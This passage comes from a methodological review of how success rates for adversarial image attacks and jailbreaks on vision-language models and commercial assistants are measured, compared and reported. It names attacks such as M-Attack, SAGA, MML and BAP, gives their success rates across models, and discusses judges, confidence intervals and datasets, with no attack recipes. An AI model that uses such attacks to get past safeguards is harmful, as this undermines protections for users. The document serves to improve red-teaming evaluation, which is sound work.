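| Budget | 4/255 or 16/255, M-Attack on GPT-4o | 26% and 95% | 69 |
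| Surrogates | two pairs of encoders, M-Attack-V2 on Claude 3.7 | 6% and 70% | 64 |
| Attacked model | Seed 2.0 or LLaVA-1.6, M-Attack | 12.6% and 73.9% | 61 |
| Keywords required | all or a quarter, SAGA on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22% and 83% | 61 |
| Similarity threshold | 0.8 or 0.3, SAGA on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% and 72% | 53 |
| Judge | Claude Sonnet 4.6 or gpt-oss-20b, SAGA on Gemini 2.5 Flash | 26% and 49% | 23 |
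| Images | 1,000 or 100 pairs, IAU-FOA on Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74% and 89% | 15 |

The order of the first six rows means little, because each gap depends on how far the researchers changed the factor. SAGA's rate on Gemini 2.5 Flash changes by 23 points between the two commonly used thresholds, 0.3 and 0.5, which is as much as it changes when the judge is changed. The choice of attacked model also matters outside commercial assistants. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) reports targeted success above 45 per cent on the small open model Granite-Vision-3.2-2B and around 2 per cent on Phi-3.5-Vision.

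The table omits the number of attempts because the controlled tests of it used text. In those tests, the gap reached 48 points on one small model, so the number of attempts is probably one of the large causes of differences between published figures.

The first six rows describe differences that change α itself, and only the last two describe errors in measuring it. Better judges and larger samples would therefore leave most of the disagreement between published figures in place.

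### Whether rankings survive

Rankings may still be reliable when the absolute rates are wrong. If a judge is 20 points too strict on every attack, the best attack still comes first. Gallivanone and colleagues ask readers to treat their rates as relative indicators of robustness, and the SAGA paper argues that SAGA's lead holds even though the absolute rates change with the judge.

There is good evidence that attacks keep their ranking under different scoring methods when one team compares attacks with clearly different success rates. In the SAGA paper, three judges scored three attacks on five models, and SAGA came first in all 15 comparisons. The judges also ranked the five models in the same order, apart from one tie. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) counts keywords at three levels of strictness on six models,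 and its own attack leads in 15 of the 18 combinations. The two laboratories that tested GPT-5.4 also ranked six older attacks in the same order, except that the top two, MPCAttack and M-Attack-V2, swapped places.

Rankings of models are less reliable because they can depend on the judge. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a text jailbreak that a rule-based judge scored at 24 per cent on Claude Haiku and 40 per cent on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A judge based on ChatGPT gave 64 and 36 per cent, reversing the ranking.

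Changing the attack can also change how models rank, even when the judge stays the same. In *One Attack to Fool Them All*, Grok 4.3 is the second most vulnerable of ten commercial models under M-Attack-V2 (79.6 per cent) but the sixth most vulnerable under MPCAttack (66.3 per cent). Gemini 3.1's figure rises from 66.7 per cent under M-Attack-V2 to 77.6 per cent under MPCAttack. Neither attack is stronger against both models, and Gemini 3.1 is safer than Grok 4.3 only under M-Attack-V2.

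The ranking of defences can also depend on the kind of image. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, tested CLIP encoders on pictures with misleading text and on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong. They found that robust versions of CLIP can be more vulnerable than the ordinary version on such images. A model that does better under small perturbations is therefore not necessarily more robust in general.

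### Confidence intervals for 100 images

Many of the headline rates for commercial assistants come from 100 images. For an observed rate $\hat p$ on *n* images, the Wilson method gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\ \pm\ z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},\qquad z=1.96$$

With 100 images, a rate of 95 per cent has a confidence interval of roughly 89 to 98 per cent, and a rate of 40 per cent has one of roughly 31 to 50. With 1,000 images, the interval around 40 per cent shrinks to 37 to 43. These intervals account only for chance in which images the researchers sampled, so if the judge is biased, the true rate could lie well outside them.

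To compare two attacks, we need an interval for the difference. If the two tests used separate samples, it is approximately

$$(\hat p_A-\hat p_B)\ \pm\ 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p_A(1-\hat p_A)}{n}+\frac{\hat p_B(1-\hat p_B)}{n}}$$

On GPT-6 Astra, M-Attack-V2 leads M-Attack by 60 to 40 per cent, and the interval for the difference, 6 to 34 points, excludes zero. The interval also excludes zero on GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It includes zero, at least by this method, on Gemini 3.8 Flash, where the lead is 95 to 88 per cent, and on Grok 4.7, where it is 98 to 95.

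Testing on a thousand images makes comparisons more precise, but small differences can still be due to chance. Jia and colleagues report 67.2 per cent for IAU-FOA on GPT-5.4 and 39.0 per cent for MPCAttack, a lead of 28 points with a margin of error of about 4. MPCAttack led M-Attack-V2 by 0.7 points in one paper and trailed it by 3.0 in the other. Both gaps are within the margin of error, so the change in order doesn't show that either attack is stronger.

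The same caution applies to question answering. On 100 questions put to four models, the SAGA paper reports that SAGA lowered average accuracy from 71.3 to 44.3 per cent and M-Attack lowered it to 46.9 per cent. Both attacks clearly reduce accuracy, but the 2.6-point difference between them is too small to show which reduces it more.

### Comparing attacks on the same images

The interval above is often wider than it needs to be, because most papers run all their attacks on the same images. Some images are easier than others for every attack, and comparing the attacks image by image removes this shared variation.

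Suppose attack A succeeds on 60 of 100 images and attack B on 50, with this overlap:

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 45 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 35 |

The 80 images on which both attacks succeed or both fail say nothing about which is better. Call the other two counts *b* = 15 and *c* = 5. The difference and its standard error are

$$d=\frac{b-c}{n},\qquad \text{SE}\approx\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{(b+c)-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

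Here the difference is 10 points with a standard error of 4.4, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about 1.5 to 18.5 points. The formula for separate samples gives −4 to 24 points, which would leave open whether A is better. If the attacks had succeeded independently, with *b* = 30 and *c* = 20, the two formulas would have given the same interval.

For example, Jia and colleagues ran three attacks on six commercial models with 1,000 image pairs, and ran them again with 100 pairs as the undefended baseline for a test of defences. The table gives the average success rates.

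| Attack | 1,000 pairs | 100 pairs | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack-V2 | 53.7% | 63.8% | 10.1 |
| MPCAttack | 58.9% | 69.0% | 10.1 |
| IAU-FOA | 75.0% | 85.5% | 10.5 |

All three rates were about ten points higher on the 100 pairs than on the 1,000, while the gaps between the attacks changed by less than half a point. The smaller set seems to have been easier for every attack. Comparing IAU-FOA's rate on 1,000 pairs with MPCAttack's on 100 would therefore show a lead of 6 points instead of 16. Jia and colleagues chose IAU-FOA's settings using tests on 100 pairs, which could have favoured their own attack, but the rates for the other two attacks rose just as much.

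Most papers don't publish the overlap, so readers can't do the paired calculation themselves. For example, replacing one component of IAU-FOA with a simpler version lowered its average success on 100 pairs from 85.5 to 81.2 per cent. The rate fell on all six models, by 1 to 7 points. These six drops are not independent evidence for the component, because all the models were tested on the same images and a few unusual images could have affected every result. The results for each image would show whether this happened.

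Pairing also can't correct a judge whose error rates differ between the two attacks.

### Shared datasets and how they age

A shared dataset lets everyone test the same inputs. Gallivanone and colleagues list several earlier datasets for vision-language models. MM-SafetyBench has 5,040 image-text pairs, JailBreakV-28K has 20,000 text jailbreaks and 8,000 image-based ones, and B-AVIBench has about 316,000 altered images and instructions.

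The PHANTOM dataset contains 47,524 attacks, generated on six open models with five methods from 7,826 harmful requests in 55 subcategories. Three of the methods, MML, FC Attack and CSDJ, put harmful text inside the image, so PHANTOM mostly doesn't test small perturbations. The comparison between models uses 20 attacks per subcategory for each method, 1,100 in all, with every reply scored by the same public classifier.

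Gallivanone and colleagues use the same requests, attacks and judge for every model, but nobody checked the replies by hand, so the judge's error rate on each model is unknown. They also count an empty reply as a failed attack, and Claude models gave far more empty replies than GPT models did. Empty replies probably come from filters around the model, so the rates describe the commercial service and not the model alone.

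The table shows the success rates on successive versions of two companies' models.

| Attack | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAP | 8% | 44% | 39% | 16% | 49% |
| IDEATOR | 9% | 33% | 26% | 30% | 38% |
| MML | 56% | 3% | 15% | 76% | 85% |
| FC Attack | 71% | 63% | 67% | 61% | 71% |
| CSDJ | 78% | 75% | 78% | 79% | 83% |

Claude would appear far safer in version 4.7 than in version 4.6 on a benchmark that contained only the MML attack, but far less safe on one that contained only BAP. The average over all five attacks obscures both changes because it stays nearly constant, at 44, 43 and 45 per cent for the three versions.

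The first category in the MML row should contain 80 attacks, so every rate there should be a multiple of 1.25 per cent. Opus 4.6's rate of 71.95 per cent is not a multiple of 1.25, but it matches 59 successes out of 82. The models therefore didn't all receive the same MML attacks, but a discrepancy this small can't explain a fall from 56 to 3 per cent.

Fixed attacks become less informative as models change. A company can train its next model on a public dataset or filter out a known format, and Chouldechova and colleagues point out that such training makes the old test invalid for comparing versions. A high attack success rate on an old dataset is still a warning, but a low rate may show only that the company has dealt with those particular attacks, and an attacker could change the format. RobustBench avoids much of this problem by running the same attack program afresh on each classifier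 instead of reusing a fixed set of images. For closed assistants, the nearest equivalent is to recompute transfer attacks with newer surrogate models.

A fixed protocol can also preserve a judge's mistakes. HarmBench, the text benchmark, fixes the length of replies because its designers found that longer replies had lower success rates. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's errors cause this drop, since adding text to a harmful reply rarely makes it harmless. Fixing the length makes the results more consistent but doesn't establish which length gives the correct success rate.

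### What a study should report

Chouldechova and colleagues recommend defining what the test measures, checking that the test items fit that definition, and reporting the judge's errors separately for each model and attack. For altered images, a reader needs the following to interpret a rate:

- the attacker's access, the exact surrogates, the perturbation budget and the number of optimisation steps
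- the goal, the success criterion, the text that the judge compares with the reply, and the threshold, including whether a score exactly on it counts
- the exact model version ("Claude 4.6" could mean Sonnet or Opus), the dates of the queries, the prompt, the decoding settings and any limit on reply length
- the number of attacks and replies per image, and whether one success is enough
- the number of images, how the researchers chose them, and whether they also used them to tune the attack
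- the rates for unaltered images and for random noise within the same budget, under the same criterion and with the same number of attempts
- how the study counts refusals, empty replies and vague descriptions
- the judge's version and instructions, with its sensitivity and specificity against human labels for each model and attack
- a confidence interval, and the variation between complete runs of the attack (*Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* gives the mean and standard deviation of four)
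- every reply and verdict, labelled by image, so that others can apply a different criterion or compare two attacks in pairs
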